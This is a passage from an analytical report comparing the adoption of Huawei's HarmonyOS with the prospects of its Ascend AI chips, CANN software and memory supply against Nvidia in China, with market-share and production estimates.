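ITIF writes that HarmonyOS has "nearly a billion users", but this figure counts each device as a user and includes many that run Android-compatible versions. Huawei's ecosystem had passed 800 million devices in January 2024, nine months before HarmonyOS 5 went on sale. So at least four fifths of the billion devices predate HarmonyOS 5, although some of the phones among them have since switched to it.

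The larger count comes from the industry ministry and covers OpenHarmony, the open-source project that Huawei created by donating the basic parts of HarmonyOS to a foundation. TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world's third-largest mobile operating system, China's MIIT says* (2026) mentions that OpenHarmony is used in cars, home appliances and petrochemical plants. Devices such as washing machines don't need phone apps like WeChat, so the number of them running OpenHarmony is weak evidence of whether Huawei has replaced Android.

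The best measure of that is Huawei's own count of devices running versions 5 to 7. On 24 November 2026, 25 months after launch, the company announced that the count had passed 100 million. An outside tracker, Qimiao Toolbox, had reached a similar estimate eight days earlier, but it used data from Huawei's app store, so the two figures aren't independent. Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) cites a Chinese commentator who puts the total at about 7.8% of China's mobile users. The share of phone users is somewhat lower, since the count includes tablets and computers.

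In August 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that HarmonyOS had more than 100,000 native apps and that over 400,000 apps were available on its phones, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026). Much of the difference is probably "meta-services", lightweight programs that users open without installing them, so the 460,000 "applications and services" that Huawei announced in November are a poor guide to how many apps developers have rewritten. Still, 100,000 native apps is a big increase on the 15,000 native apps and meta-services available at launch.

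Anyone can register as a developer, and Huawei's announcement didn't include the number who are active. Twelve million registrations is about 120 for every native app. Large apps have large teams, but many of the registered developers have probably never published anything.

The best independent evidence is Counterpoint Research's tracking of phone sales by operating system. HarmonyOS had 22% of sales in China in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of iOS at 18% and behind Android at 60%. This share is much higher than 7.8% because it covers only new phones, and most people use a phone they bought earlier. The series also includes the Android-compatible versions of HarmonyOS. HarmonyOS already had 17% in the third quarter of 2024, so it has gained about five percentage points since Huawei dropped Android.

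Worldwide, the figure is 5%. If China buys between a fifth and a quarter of the world's phones, Chinese sales alone account for nearly all of it. So far, the Android-free version of HarmonyOS is used on phones almost entirely in China. Huawei's phones abroad still come with the Android-based EMUI, according to Gizchina, and Huawei has given no firm date for changing that.

### Self-reliance, or one company's phones

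Chinese state media treat the 100 million devices as proof that sanctions can't hold back the country's technology. *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, head of an industry alliance, arguing that each cut-off has pushed China to develop its own alternative faster. Xia Yubin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Xinhua that others can follow the path HarmonyOS took.

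ABI Research's *Huawei Officially Launches its HarmonyOS NEXT Operating System* notes that Nokia, Samsung and BlackBerry all failed to establish their own app platforms, and none of them was under sanctions. Despite sanctions, Huawei now has an operating system that Google can't withdraw and that runs the apps most people in China use every day.

HarmonyOS runs almost entirely on Huawei's own devices. Its 22% share of Chinese sales is close to Huawei's 21% share of shipments, which leaves little room for any other manufacturer. In 2024, ABI Research left open whether Xiaomi, OPPO or vivo would adopt the system. They have good reason not to, because they would depend on a direct competitor for their software and would still need Android for their customers abroad. Huawei didn't have to persuade them, because it could put HarmonyOS on every phone it sold in China and offer it as an update to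 existing Huawei users.

This makes Huawei's path harder to copy than Xia suggests. Huawei started with a popular phone brand, a chip design company and a home market where Google's services were already missing. It also had official help. Wang and colleagues report that more than 3,000 government bodies and companies had begun adapting their office apps to HarmonyOS by April 2025. A company without these advantages could also stay compatible at first and drop compatibility later, but it might never reach the point where Tencent felt obliged to support HarmonyOS.

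It is also too early to know how many developers will stay. Li (2026) argues in *HarmonyOS Overtakes Apple's iOS in China* that HarmonyOS can sustain itself only if developers earn enough to keep investing. Huawei's 10-billion-yuan support plan was due to run for three years from August 2023, and that period is now over. If small developers let their HarmonyOS versions fall behind, it will mean that the 100,000 native apps were built more because of Huawei's money than because of demand from users.

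## Whether the precedents carry over to AI chips

HarmonyOS shows that Huawei can replace an important American product while under sanctions. For Huawei to replace Nvidia in China, Chinese companies have to want its Ascend chips, the chips' software has to be good enough, and Chinese factories have to make enough of them. Xinchuang and HarmonyOS are much more informative about demand and software than about chip production.

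### How analysts use the precedents

ITIF comes closest to drawing the analogy. In an October 2025 report, it uses HarmonyOS to argue that US controls on Huawei backfired by giving the company a reason to develop technology it used to buy. Huawei spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023, and says it replaced more than 13,000 components in 2023 alone. The central and Shenzhen governments gave it about $30 billion to buy two chip plants and build at least three more. American suppliers lost an estimated $33 billion in sales from 2021 to 2024. ITIF includes Ascend in the same argument, citing reports that Huawei can offer a substitute for Nvidia's H20.

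This argument has some weak points. ITIF notes that Huawei began its preparations years before the sanctions, so the company might have built part of HarmonyOS without them. Matching the H20 is also a low bar, because Nvidia weakened that chip for the Chinese market. ITIF relayed an expectation that Huawei's Ascend 910D would match the H100, but Huawei's flagship for 2026 was instead the Ascend 950, which has roughly half the H100's arithmetic performance according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. ITIF also accepts that Huawei would not have the scale to meet Chinese demand within the following year.

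Other writers draw different lessons from HarmonyOS. Wang and colleagues see it as a model for technological self-reliance in general. Sacks (2026), in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS*, agrees that the cut-off fuelled Huawei's drive for self-sufficiency, but she focuses on whether HarmonyOS could bring Chinese AI assistants to users around the world.

The main optimistic and sceptical cases about Huawei's Ascend chips rest on evidence other than these precedents. García-Herrero and Martens, who mention neither Xinchuang nor HarmonyOS, are optimistic because China's protected market can support Huawei's software while it matures, and because PyTorch compatibility makes switching easier. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't make enough chips, and Epoch AI agrees. Both cases could be right,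 because the first is mainly about the Chinese market and the second is about manufacturing capacity.

### Demand already exceeds supply

Nvidia held about 62% of China's AI server market in the first half of 2025, against 35% for Chinese chips, according to IDC figures relayed by the World Internet Conference (2026). In May 2026 Nvidia said it had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. In September Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could count, but that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to East Money's *Huawei's Xu Zhijun* (2026).

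Both companies have a reason to say that Nvidia has lost much of its share in China. Huawei wants to look like the winner, and Nvidia wants Washington to believe that export controls drive customers to Huawei. Huawei's count also probably misses smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Still, Nvidia's share has very likely fallen a long way, given how few H200s Beijing has let in.

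Xinchuang's processors sold poorly to customers who were free to choose, but demand for Ascend exceeds supply. Xu said in Huxiu's *Huawei's Rotating Chairman* (2026) that Huawei sells as many chips as it can make. He expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's possibly later. Because of the shortage, Huawei serves domestic customers first and sends very few chips abroad.

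Despite strong demand for Ascend, Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. If Washington and Beijing let Nvidia sell freely, Huawei could lose many of these customers, at least for training. Beijing can prevent that by continuing to restrict imports. In *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Wendy Chang, an analyst at the think tank MERICS, calls Beijing's push for domestic chips "a giant bet that domestic technology could compete".

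### CANN's record with developers

Many early users of CANN struggled with it. McMahon quotes a Huawei researcher who told the Financial Times that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use". In February 2025, an intern who had worked with the Ascend 910B for six months described "a road full of pitfalls", and had needed Huawei's engineers to solve some of the problems. One reader replied that CANN would probably take until 2027 to mature.

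People with no complaints are less likely to post, so these accounts may be unrepresentative. But DeepSeek, which has some of China's best engineers, also failed when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. It couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's staff, Epoch AI reports, and it went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has since made CANN easier to work with. It has released many of the components as open source, which lets developers fix problems themselves, and committed tens of thousands of chips to the developer community. Huawei also added support for SIMT, the thread-based execution model on which CUDA is built, to its Ascend 950 chip. Developers still have to port their CUDA code, but they should have to redesign less of it. Xinchuang provides some support for this choice, because its best-selling processors were the ones that could run existing software.

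### What DeepSeek has done on Ascend

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised V4 for Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. It matters a lot which part, because in pre-training, when a model learns from trillions of words, thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly. Much of post-training involves generating answers and scoring them, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication.

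In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Working from the transcript, Cunningham estimates that they could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users and handle much of V4's post-training. He found no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The best evidence that Chinese chips can be used for pre-training comes from Meituan, a food delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. Cunningham infers that it was probably the 64 GB Ascend 910B or a similar chip, and finds Meituan's account technically plausible.

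So the R2 failure is no longer a good reason to think that large training runs on Chinese chips are impossible, though they may still be inefficient. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long its run took or how much of the chips' performance it achieved, and LongCat is well behind the leading models.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released a set of open-source tools for Ascend. The main one is a version of TileLang, a simpler language than Ascend C for writing kernels. Five libraries come with it, covering work such as matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips, and each matches a library DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia. *Taking Aim at Nvidia's CUDA* (Long, 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that their speed approaches the hardware's limit in several key tests. DeepSeek also says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

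The open-source tools that DeepSeek and Huawei released for Ascend could save other labs a great deal of work, but those labs would still depend on Huawei's own software, because the tools build on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). DeepSeek also had close support from Huawei's engineers, so a lab without that help may find the same job harder. The nearest parallel with HarmonyOS is WeChat, where Huawei also worked with an important developer, Tencent, to fix its platform. But Tencent's new code mainly benefited WeChat, while DeepSeek's kernels are available to everyone who uses Ascend.

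### Is porting AI code easier than winning over app makers?

torch_npu does a similar job to the Android framework in early HarmonyOS, as both let people bring existing software to a Huawei product. Huawei was slow to give up the Android framework. It launched the Mate 70 phone in November 2024, a month after HarmonyOS 5, but shipped it with the Android-compatible version 4.3, according to Lu, in *From Mate70 to HarmonyOS NEXT*.

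Android compatibility solved more of Huawei's software problem than torch_npu does. An Android app could run on HarmonyOS without any work by its developer, whereas torch_npu can't translate kernels written in CUDA. But Huawei can keep torch_npu for as long as it likes. No single company controls PyTorch, so Huawei has much less reason to drop it than it had to drop Google's Android.

Huawei also has fewer developers to win over. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese labs to train frontier models over the next two years. According to Huxiu, he also says that new programming languages are closing the gap with CUDA and that leading labs care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. Liao is not a neutral source, but DeepSeek's adoption of TileLang supports his view.

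AI-written code will probably help more with kernels than it has with apps. An agent can check a kernel by comparing its output with that of a known correct version, then time it and try again. Apps are harder to check automatically because they have many screens and features that depend on outside services. Huawei's migration tool for apps, for example, left many features broken or untested. But a large training run also requires engineers to keep tens of thousands of chips synchronised and recover when some fail, and tests on individual kernels don't reveal problems with either.

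Huawei seems able to overcome the software barrier for its largest customers, though Epoch AI still puts CANN years behind CUDA. Smaller developers with unusual code will probably have trouble for longer.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

AI chips repeatedly fetch a model's parameters from memory, so a fast processor is wasted if the data arrives slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires between them. In December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM to China. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume.

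Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table shows where it thinks their memory will come from.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

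Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half use no HBM, which makes them less useful for work that depends on fast memory. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for running finished models, and in September it was still testing the large 950DT systems meant for training, according to Phoenix's *Xu Zhijun* (2026).

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative, but it expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's phone sales collapsed when it used up its stock of TSMC chips. This time it has a domestic supplier that is expanding quickly. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

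As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each Ascend chip will matter more. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei still plans to double performance with each generation, mainly by putting more silicon in each package. It may be moving faster than expected, since in September it introduced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which Epoch AI had listed for late 2027. The Ascend 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving too.

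Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits vertically. It is starting with phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions, and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030. HarmonyOS phones may therefore help Ascend by giving Huawei a large market in which to practise. But AI processors will be much harder to stack, because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks would have two good dies if each die were as large as the biggest AI processors.

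### Working out the gap

A company's useful computing output in a year depends on three quantities:

output = number of chips × performance per chip × share of that performance realised

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 supply the first two. Dividing total H100-equivalents by the number of chips gives the average performance of each.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
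| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Output on paper | 880,000 | 23 million |

In theoretical performance, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Software mostly affects how much of that performance users realise. If CANN became as efficient as CUDA and both companies' customers realised 40%, Huawei would deliver 352,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 9.2 million, so the ratio would still be 3.8%. If Ascend users realised 30%, which Huawei has reported for one carefully tuned training run, the ratio would fall to 2.9%. Even if Ascend chips ran at their full theoretical speed while Nvidia's stayed at 40%, the ratio would be less than 10%.

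The estimates could be wrong, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share rises to only 6%. McGuire had earlier estimated about 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei would make 2 million chips, and expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

HarmonyOS is least useful as a precedent for chip supply. Once Tencent had rewritten WeChat for HarmonyOS, it could supply the app to another million phones at almost no cost. To make another million Ascend chips, Huawei would need another million sets of processors and memory, however good the software is.

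### Enough for China without parity

To replace Nvidia in China, Huawei would only have to meet Chinese demand, not match Nvidia's worldwide output. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the export controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's 880,000 is about 19% of that. This is only a rough measure of what China would buy, but it suggests a large shortage even there. Other Chinese chipmakers add some capacity (Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025), but they compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines and CXMT's memory.

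China can still do a lot with this capacity. Running finished models, or inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, which suits the newer Ascend chips. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three Ascend 950DTs in inference, with similar energy use per word produced, and eight to ten in large-scale training. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s might take five. He concludes that China is approaching practical self-sufficiency, but with a substantial loss of efficiency.

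Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of its individual chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD up to 8,192. This works well for models made of many specialised parts, called experts, because Huawei can spread the experts over more chips. But distant chips in the SuperPoD have to share connections, while every chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei says its design can make a million processors work like one computer, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the SuperPoD's network performs.

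Big clusters also use up scarce chips. Huawei is testing one with 256,000 chips, equal to about 17% of its estimated production for 2026. Liao considers roughly 200,000 chips a suitable size for training the next generation of models. If six or seven Chinese labs each wanted a cluster that large, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips, or about four years' production of the 950DT at the 2026 rate. Huawei should be able to increase production as CXMT expands, and labs can train on older Ascend chips, but for the next year or two some labs will probably have to wait, share or find Nvidia chips elsewhere.
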